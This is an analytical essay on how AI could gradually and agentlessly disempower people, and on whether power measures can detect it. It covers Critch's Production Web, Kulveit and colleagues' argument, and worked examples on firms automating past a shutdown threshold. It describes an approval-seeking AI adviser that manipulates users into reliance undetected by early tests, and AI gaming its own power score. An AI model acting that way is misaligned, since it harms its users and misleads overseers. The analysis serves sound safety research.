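Critch writes that if one of the Production Web stories came true, people could explain it in two ways. They could say that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause, or that competitive pressure to produce more gradually excluded people from control of the world, and then from existence. He thinks these explanations are as compatible as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. They suggest different remedies, and he wants both. One is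 to give every agent strong preferences against marginalising people. The other is to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

Most individualists could accept that the explanations are compatible, because competitive pressure consists of what rivals, customers and investors do. Mentioning the pressure still adds information because, as List and Spiekermann might point out, it implies that other companies in the same position would have produced much the same result.

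Critch declines to call the process itself an agent, because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to do so anyway, he informally suggests that a process running on several agents could count as an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. This definition seems too broad, since even a traffic jam continues when any one driver leaves.

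Critch recommends looking for control loops, which correct departures from a course, as a thermostat does. Competition can act as such a loop. If a company keeps its human managers and becomes slower, automated rivals take its business, and the economy becomes more automated anyway. Nobody needs to have chosen that direction, whereas a thermostat's owner sets the temperature. Critch doesn't think all such processes are harmful, and he favours one in which private regulators would compete to find ways of reducing the risks of AI.

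Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained "agent-agnostic" to mean that roles and their relations, such as the one between producers and consumers, explain the major decisions in these processes better than the particular agents do. An investigator should therefore ask whether a market has monopolies, unions or regulators influenced by the industry before asking what any one firm may do. Gilbert considered certain market failures the most likely route to disaster and thought they might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. If a single government could prevent the disaster through such action, the disaster would not be agentless disempowerment in the strict sense, even if roles explained it well.

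### Structural risk

The idea that AI can do harm without a culprit predates 2021. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) complained that analysts sorted the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one agent who could have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, borrowing the contrast between structure and agency from social science. They assumed that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

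Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen the war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. These pressures help explain the engineers' decision, but Uber, a group agent, could have left the brake on. Structure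 can therefore contribute to a harm that an agent could have prevented.

Later writers use the term in a compatible way. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue that "structural" describes a way of looking at risks, not a separate class of them. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, though one can ask how much structural causes matter to a particular danger. They call this essentially the same idea as Critch's. Critch saw a difference of emphasis, because he thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to the control loops that keep a harmful process going.

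The word "structural" can also imply a judgement about blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that it suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Lukes had the same worry about officials who blamed the system after Hurricane Katrina. Uber's engineers could use the word that way, but nothing in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument excuses them.

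### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment rests on six claims, some about who holds power and others about why they lose it. They call an economy, a state or an AI system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

| Claim | Bearers or sources |
|---|---|
| People influence systems such as governments and economies, which shape the future and are fairly well aligned, though not automatically | Both |
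| People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems need their labour and thought | Bearers: where their influence comes from |
| As the systems come to need people less, people lose both kinds of influence, and outcomes may drift away from what they want | Both |
| Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Sources |
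| Misalignment in one system can make others worse | Sources |
| If the systems become misaligned enough, people will probably become disempowered | Bearers |

Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens for the point that people influence systems that in turn shape their future. But Giddens's theory, in which structure consists of rules and resources that people use, gives little guidance about a society where machines do most of the remembering and applying of rules.

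Much of the argument depends on the distinction between explicit and implicit influence. Workers and consumers influence the economy explicitly when they strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because companies need workers and workers spend their wages on things they want. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. Citizens influence a state explicitly by voting, and implicitly because it needs them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats the families of its police and soldiers risks a coup, and individual officers can refuse an order. People usually have implicit influence without trying to exercise it, so it resembles what Abizadeh calls structural power.

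The best historical evidence that implicit influence matters comes from states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues report that such states depend less on their citizens, who take less part in politics because they pay little tax. This supports the claim that people lose influence when the state needs them less, but not the claim about how severe the loss would be. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a fall in the state's need for taxpayers. But every oil state has still needed human police and clerks, so none shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

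Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment as an inability to command resources or influence outcomes. This is a loss of "power to", so people can be disempowered without anyone gaining power over them. The definition presumably covers what people can do together as well as individually, since hardly anyone can influence a national economy alone even now.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich but command a shrinking share of the economy, most of which eventually serves AI operations. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before while the cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer take any meaningful part in decisions, or they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps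 because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, which receive food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor influence.

The cattle comparison shows that an aligned system could satisfy everything people want while giving them no influence over it. In Barry's terms, such people would be lucky but not powerful. If the system changed, they could do nothing about it. Relative disempowerment may therefore be a serious loss even for people whose standard of living never falls.

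Kulveit and colleagues also explain why governments might fail to repair the damage. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the state taxes AI profits to support everyone. People keep their incomes, but they lose political influence because they depend on the state's payments and it no longer needs their taxes. A country could instead restrict AI, but it might then fall behind countries that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues regard most restrictions as stopgaps that need international agreement.

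Some of the disempowerment in this account is intended, even though no AI has to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues observe that rulers may prefer AI officials because they don't build rival power bases or act on their consciences. A government that automates its police for that reason intends to reduce somebody's power. The disempowerment is closer to agentless when companies replace workers to keep up with their rivals, because no company needs to want the workers to lose political influence.

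Sahoo (2026) supports this argument in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, which focuses on institutions that bypass human deliberation because they find it slow and expensive. Each time they do so, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision. Sahoo describes the result as a rational equilibrium that requires no malice. In his simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures depend on the assumptions of a model in a short workshop paper and should not be read as forecasts. The claim that people lose skills they no longer practise is more plausible than the estimated timelines.

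### Why would an aligned company fail its shareholders?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that competition could produce the outcome in Critch's stories. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, he argued, it would automate, trade and invest as fast as its rivals, because that would make the shareholders richer. But it would also hand over the proceeds when they asked, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano concluded that competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why their owners get nothing. He suspected that the AI systems in the stories were simply misaligned.

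Critch answered with the example of a company run by an automated chief executive. At first it often consults its board, which slows the company down. Its rivals' automated executives have stopped consulting their boards, so the board tells it to go ahead without asking, even if it warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and small losses can add up. If a system kept 99.99 per cent of its alignment at each of a million steps, it would have practically none left at the end.

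Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners content from day to day while moving steadily further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "misalignment" and partly about how much of a burden consultation is. If an AI can accurately predict what its board would say, the board loses nothing by skipping the meeting. If it can't, the boards face the same problem as the households on the potholed lane, because each gains by cutting meetings whatever the others do.

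The answer affects where one looks for the source of the loss of control. If Christiano is right, a board could protect its shareholders by using a better AI, and the developers who supplied a bad one are natural people to blame. If Critch is right, a board can refuse to speed up but can't change the outcome, much like Steinbeck's tractor driver. Governments might still be able to change it. Another participant in the discussion argued that the United States and China already regulate companies for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction, and that the leading powers are few enough to negotiate. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that competing cultures would race each other into human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

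Christiano also argued that preserving human values takes too few resources for competition to eliminate them quickly. He imagined an economy where the average saver puts aside 99 per cent of their income and one person puts aside only 95 per cent, spending the rest on living well. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half.

The fall is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. While the economy grows by a factor of 10⁴, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10^(4 × 0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by about a third, to 69 per cent of what it was. The person falls behind by roughly half a doubling, which may be where Christiano's figure came from.

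| Share of income saved | Growth in the saver's wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (the average) | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

The correction strengthens Christiano's argument, but the table also shows how much that argument depends on people being able to live on a small part of their income. Someone who saves half becomes about a hundred times richer but loses nearly all their relative influence, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute for goods in fixed supply. If the price of land rose as fast as the whole economy grew, even the person saving 95 per cent could afford about a third less land than before.

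The calculation also assumes that everyone owns capital and earns the same return. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people's claim on the economy comes from their work, so a worker whom AI replaces may have nothing to invest. They also cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with a great deal of capital and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano himself thought war and insecure property rights were more plausible dangers than a low savings rate.

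Kulveit and colleagues could give a more general answer, since they say that society can drift from human interests even while every AI follows its local instructions. By itself, this claim only restates Critch's position, because it doesn't explain why owners couldn't instruct their AI systems to stop. Their point about people who live on wages is stronger. A company could serve its shareholders perfectly and still help disempower everyone who owns no shares.

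### Resistance

Christiano's objection concerns what AI systems would do for their owners. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, focuses on what everyone else would do. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe. On his reading, these accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, and they neglect theories of conflict and collective action.

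Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that neither had much lasting direct effect, but notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising, and that unions in the creative industries have already struck over its use. He imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a resistance movement of those it has displaced. He also expects outcomes to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ, so he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide.

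Jedlička's title refers to what might happen if people expected a technological singularity, a threshold at which AI transforms the world. Fear could lead them to restrict AI or fight over it before anyone reached that threshold. He calls such a break in social life, caused by anticipation, a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

Jedlička is too harsh in saying that Kulveit and colleagues leave out feedback that limits the danger. They describe how strikes, elections and the threat of revolt have restrained companies and governments, and argue that AI will weaken these restraints. They expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to let a state stop unrest before it becomes effective, and discuss why the economy, the state and culture might fail to correct one another. Jedlička mentions their point about security forces but considers it marginal to their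 account.

The disagreement then depends largely on timing. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd only while the army still uses soldiers. If people resist early, they may keep their influence, but if the first changes bring cheap goods and generous retirement packages, as in Critch's stories, they may not object until they have lost most of their means of resisting. Neither side offers a way to estimate whether resistance or that loss would come first. Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt.

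Conflict would also affect whether the loss was agentless. If a resistance movement fought a government or an alliance of AI companies and lost, its members would know who defeated them, and the winners would have intended at least part of the result. Jedlička's objection therefore casts more doubt on disempowerment that nobody directs than on disempowerment in general.

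## Whether agent-centred measures exclude agentless disempowerment by definition

If firms could automate people out of control merely by keeping up with one another, AI safety researchers need measures that would reveal the loss. Someone who believes that structures have power might doubt that agent-centred measures can do this. The charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agent-centred measures assign power only to agents.
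2. So if someone loses power, some agent must have gained it or brought about the loss.
3. In agentless disempowerment, no agent has done either.
4. So these measures cannot register agentless disempowerment.

The first premise is true of the formulas in use, since even Heitzig and Potham's score for a population depends only on its members' scores. The third premise is slightly stronger than the definition of agentless disempowerment, because shareholders might gain from a loss they neither intended nor could have prevented. But in some clear cases nobody gains, so the charge depends on the second premise.

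The second premise does not follow from the first, because a formula can assign power only to people and still record losses that no person caused. When a landslide closes half the roads from a coach station, the traveller there loses one bit of power, and no one else's score has to rise to offset the loss.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* supports this point by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, AI makes it easy to fabricate evidence, but courts still find it hard to check, so they may become worse at establishing what happened. A forger may win a case this way, but forgers in general don't gain control over the courts.

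Some measures build in the second premise because they score the effect of a particular agent's conduct. Yang and colleagues define a bystander's disempowerment as the difference that one assistant makes, and Turner's penalty is based on how one AI's action changes its own abilities. A researcher who used only such measures could miss an agentless loss completely, while one who tracks people's own scores over time will miss less.

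### A market change with no culprit

Suppose a bookkeeper is sure to find work in any of eight towns. Small firms in six of the towns then switch to accounting software, each to save money, and she can now count on work in only two. No firm intended to limit her choices, and no firm could have preserved them on its own.

If we count only the eight towns as goals and ignore delay, her individual power falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and her POWER falls from 8/9 to 2/3. The firms' decisions affect both calculations only by changing what happens when she looks for work. A robot with an accurate model of local hiring would therefore detect the whole loss, so the charge fails in this case.

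But the score doesn't show what caused the loss. It would have fallen by the same two bits if employers in six towns had blacklisted her, or if a flood had destroyed the towns. Lukes would call the blacklist an exercise of power, and Hayward would want to distinguish the market change from the flood.

Repeating the calculation with something changed addresses this limit in attributing causes. If the bookkeeper's score would return to 3 bits under a different employment law or with a public retraining scheme, people could remedy her loss. The flood might pass the same test if somebody could have built a levee, which seems right.

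### Nine hundred firms, none of which makes a difference

Suppose 1,000 firms in many countries are deciding whether to replace their managers with AI. As long as fewer than 600 have automated, people can still shut the AI systems down safely, because the other firms can keep essential goods moving during the shutdown. Once 600 have automated, a shutdown would cause famine. No authority has power over enough firms to keep the number below 600, and 900 automate.

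Yang and colleagues' method would compare each firm's decision with a reference action, such as keeping its managers. But if any one of the 900 firms that automated had kept its managers, 899 would still have automated and control would still have failed. Every firm's effect is therefore zero, and so is the sum across all 1,000 firms, although people have lost the ability to shut the systems down.

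AI systems that followed Heitzig and Potham's objective could make the same mistake. If each firm had such a robot, and each robot correctly predicted what the other firms would do, none would find that its own firm's restraint preserved anyone's power. A robot that was unsure about the other firms would give some weight to the chance that its own firm would be the 600th, but this chance might be very small.

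Changing several firms' decisions at once gives a different result. If all 900 had kept their managers, people would have kept control. Any 301 would have been enough, since that leaves 599 firms, one fewer than the number needed for people to lose control. Together, the firms' decisions therefore determined whether people kept control, even though changing any one of them alone would not have affected this.

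Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, developed a framework that allows such comparisons, mainly with climate change in mind. They measure responsibility by how much the available choices could alter the probability of a bad outcome. They allow any set of agents to be assessed as a group, even if its members share no identity and cannot communicate. One condition they consider desirable is the absence of "responsibility voids", meaning that at least one group should bear some responsibility if a bad outcome was avoidable and chance played no part in it.

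This condition is compatible with agentless disempowerment because a set of 301 firms in the example is not a group agent. It has no way of making decisions, and its members may never have heard of one another. Under Heitzig and Hiller's framework, such a set can be responsible even though no agent could have prevented the loss alone.

Dividing responsibility among the firms is harder. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that depends on how many other things would have to change before one agent's choice became decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before a sixth could decide the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a figure of 1/501 for a vote of 1,001 to 0. By the same rule, 300 of the 900 firms would have to keep their managers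 before another firm's decision became decisive, so each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/301.

Heitzig and Hiller would probably assign more responsibility. They discuss someone who throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person's stone has already broken it. They argue that the thrower should bear full responsibility, because otherwise people could avoid responsibility by pointing to what others may have done. By this reasoning, a firm that automated without knowing how many others would do so is also fully responsible.

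| Method | Score for each of the 900 firms | Sum of the 900 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Compare its decision with inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Its chance of being the 600th, if the firms had automated in random order | 1/900 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/301 | about 3 |
| Heitzig and Hiller's argument about the stone | 1 | 900 |

Only the second method divides the outcome into shares. Heitzig and Hiller reject such shares because two people who shoot a victim at the same moment may each be more than half as responsible as a lone gunman. They also conclude that no measure of responsibility they tested is clearly the best. This disagreement is about blame and doesn't affect the size of the loss, because whichever row one prefers, people have lost the ability to shut the systems down.

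The limit here lies in how causes are attributed. Joint comparison fixes it, but a thousand firms form 2^1000 possible sets, so an investigator has to choose which to examine. It makes sense to start with sets that some agent could influence. For instance, if one company supplied the AI for 301 of the 900 firms, and those firms could not have bought it elsewhere, that company could have prevented the loss by refusing to sell. The loss would then not be agentless, even though an investigator who examined each customer separately would have found no cause.

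### A vote replaced by a coin

Asking the right question about people's scores reveals the first two losses, but the third barely shows up in individual scores. Suppose 1,001 people choose between outcomes A and B by majority vote. Later, the result comes to depend instead on price movements in a distant market, which are as unpredictable as a fair coin. The vote still takes place but no longer has an effect.

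To calculate a voter's individual power, take *ζ* = 2, ignore delay and count only A and B as goals. This drops the coverage axiom, the usual requirement that the current state already satisfies some goal. Because Heitzig and Potham average over other people's possible goals, the other 1,000 people in effect vote at random. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The chance that the other votes split 500 to 500 is about 0.0252. In that case the voter decides the result.
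2. If they don't split evenly, the voter's side wins half the time. Her capability for either outcome is therefore 0.0252 + 0.9748/2 ≈ 0.5126.
3. Her individual power is log₂(0.5126² + 0.5126²) ≈ −0.93 bits.
4. With the coin, her capability for each outcome is 0.5, so her individual power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

The individual voter has lost only 0.07 bits. But all 1,001 people acting together can guarantee either outcome by voting, which gives them log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit as a group. When the coin decides instead, they have −1 bit, so the group has lost two bits, the most anyone choosing between two outcomes can lose by this measure. In an electorate of 1,000,001, each voter would lose only about 0.002 bits, while the group would still lose two.

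The formula for the whole population doesn't help, because with *ξ* = 1, *P* again falls by 0.07 bits, from about −10.90 to −10.97. A simpler example shows that no formula can solve the problem while satisfying the Individualism axiom. A staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Two people set the switches at the same moment without consulting each other. If the other person's choice is random, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting what they want, whatever they do. Each therefore has −1 bit, the same as if a coin toss controlled the light. Yet together they could have made sure of either outcome. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so any population score that depends only on individual scores must also be the same.

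Individual scores can even rise when people lose the vote. If a ruler abolishes voting and always imposes A, each person has a capability of 1 for A and 0 for B, which gives 0 bits.

| What decides the outcome | Each person's power | Power of all 1,001 acting together |
|---|---|---|
| A majority vote | −0.93 bits | 1 bit |
| A coin | −1 bit | −1 bit |
| A ruler who always imposes A | 0 bits | 0 bits |

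Each person scores higher under the ruler's decree than under the vote because the formula gives higher scores to more certain outcomes, and to a single voter the result of a vote is almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Restoring the coverage axiom makes the scores positive (0.61 bits with the vote, 0.58 with the coin and 1 with the decree) but doesn't change their order.

This limit comes from the aggregation, and the obvious repair is to give groups scores of their own, as Heitzig and Potham's footnote suggests. The group can be much smaller than the electorate. If 101 people vote as a bloc and the other 900 vote at random, the bloc's choice wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the bloc's score is almost one bit.

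An individualist has no reason to reject this repair. An electorate with a working procedure for making decisions is arguably a group agent, and that agent loses its power when its vote stops having any effect. The axiom named "Individualism" leaves out group agents, so it is narrower than the view that all power belongs to agents.

The repair requires care about which groups can act together. If researchers assumed that every group could cooperate, they would credit 400,000 scattered households with the power to reorganise a region's housing. To avoid this, they could base each group's score on the means its members have to coordinate, such as a vote, a contract or a union. The households' score would then rise if they acquired such a means, and the electorate's would fall when its vote stopped counting.

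### When people come to want less

Structures can also affect what people want, and a person who has stopped wanting something may not notice that it has become impossible. Individual power offers some protection against this, because it counts the goals a person might have, whatever they actually want. Suppose coaches serve eight towns, people gradually lose interest in six of them, and the company then withdraws those six services. A traveller may not mind the withdrawal, but it still lowers her score from 3 bits to 1.

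This protection depends on who draws up the list of goals and when. Heitzig and Potham expect to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. If people no longer talk about the six towns, an updated list might include only the other two. The traveller's score would then fall to 1 bit when the list changed, even though all eight coaches were still running. It would stay at 1 bit when six of them stopped, so the measure would miss her actual loss of options.

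Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which an AI learns what a person actually wants and gives those goals more weight. That might make the AI more useful, but it would weaken the protection, because people's measured power would fall only a little when they lost something they had given up hoping for.

An appendix to their paper describes how to avoid the list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The score then depends on how finely the model divides the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. They also stress that the numbers change with the set of goals, and they are studying how an AI could exploit the choice of goals to improve its score.

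The measure also needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, and their habits can change too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies such a case. Someone who asks an AI for driving directions, and finds that they are usually right, may stop checking them and a year later be unable to work out the route alone. This can happen even with an AI that seems safe because it can only give advice, which people are free to ignore.

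Oberman represents reliance by *ε*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly the adviser's latest message builds reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. A person's power is what they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says, by following their own plan whenever they don't defer to the adviser. In Oberman's simplest example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Since the adviser could always recommend the easy task, the person can guarantee an average of only 1 − *ε*. At 40 per cent reliance (*ε* = 0.4), that is 0.6. The figure is the same even if the adviser has always recommended the hard task so far, because it could switch to recommending the easy one.

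Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded for users' approval would try to increase their reliance. In one version, each message that does so lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and closes one per cent of the remaining gap to complete reliance. More reliant users approve more in every later round, and each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. The best strategy never includes such a message if the adviser's memory is wiped every 15 rounds, but does if it is wiped every 16. If the adviser keeps its memory indefinitely and reliance doesn't fade, the best strategy is to send 64 of these messages in a row, which raises a user's reliance from zero to about 47 per cent, though a test on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

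Oberman's baseline is the most useful part of his approach for dealing with changing wants. He compares what the person could have attained alone at the start with what they can expect now, and judges both by their original wants. A person who has become used to deferring therefore still counts as having lost something.

But Oberman keeps those wants fixed and leaves measuring changes in them to future work. In a technical supplement, he relates the model to older theories of power. The model can represent getting people to do what they otherwise would not, and removing options before people can choose them. It does not represent the form of power Lukes added in *Power*, shaping people's wants so that they have no grievance.

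Oberman's model has two parties, a person and an adviser, and it would also be difficult to replace the adviser with a custom or a labour market. As the person's reliance grows, the adviser's influence grows and the person's guarantee shrinks. Within the model, the second premise of the charge is close to true. The guarantee assumes that the adviser might send the worst possible message, which is a reasonable precaution against an agent with its own aims but an odd assumption about a custom. Oberman also notes that his results concern one relationship at a time. An institution could limit people's reliance on AI, but its staff might depend on the same advisers.

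Here the limit is in the definition of power, because someone has to decide which goals count. Keeping the original list of goals partly solves the problem. It works well over a year with one adviser, but less well over several generations, when nobody who had those goals is left. People also change their minds for good reasons. Travellers may have lost interest in a town because they found somewhere better, or because its residents made them unwelcome.

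Researchers could calculate the score with both an old list of people's wants and a new one. If the loss were large only with the old list, they would know that wants and options had changed together. They could then look into the history to find out whether people had learned something or become resigned, because the formula could not distinguish the two.

### Power held by a structure itself

With these repairs, researchers could detect the losses in all four cases, though in the last they would have to judge which changes in people's wants count as losses. None of the repairs assigns any power to the labour market, competition between firms or the voting rule. Capability requires goals and behaviour directed at them, and empowerment requires actions, whereas a voting rule has no goals and takes no actions. Researchers could calculate how strongly outcomes depend on which voting rule is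 in force, but they could do the same for rainfall, so the result would not show that the rule has power.

Heitzig and Potham come closest to an exception when they explain why 2 is a natural value for *ζ*. If chance alone decides which of *k* goals a person attains, the person's score is −log₂ *k*. They suggest that one might interpret this as the person being powerless and "nature" all-powerful, the reverse of the case where the person can attain any of the goals for sure. But "nature" means everything except the person, including laws, markets and storms. Hayward could use this category only after separating the constraints that people can remedy from the rest.

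Hayward could get most of what she wants in another way. A researcher could calculate everyone's power under a suburb's present zoning law and again under a different one. The difference would show how much the law limits people and whom it limits most. The researcher could also include "the zoning law changes" among the goals of the groups it affects. Their capability for that goal would indicate how far they can help reshape the law, which is Hayward's democratic standard. If competition between suburbs defeated every attempt at reform, the capability would be low, even if no official was blocking it.

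Lukes could accept all these results and still deny that the law has power over anyone. A measure of what people have lost is therefore not faulty because it does not describe the law as having power. A critical realist has a stronger complaint, since an account that omits the powers of wholes is incomplete if such powers exist. Collective scores would cover an organised whole such as the nail workshop. For competing banks, which have no common organisation, the formulas would measure what competition does to borrowers and tenants, but researchers would need social theory to explain why the competition persists.

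Giving structures their own scores could also do harm, because officials who wanted to blame the system, as Lukes fears they would, could cite those scores.
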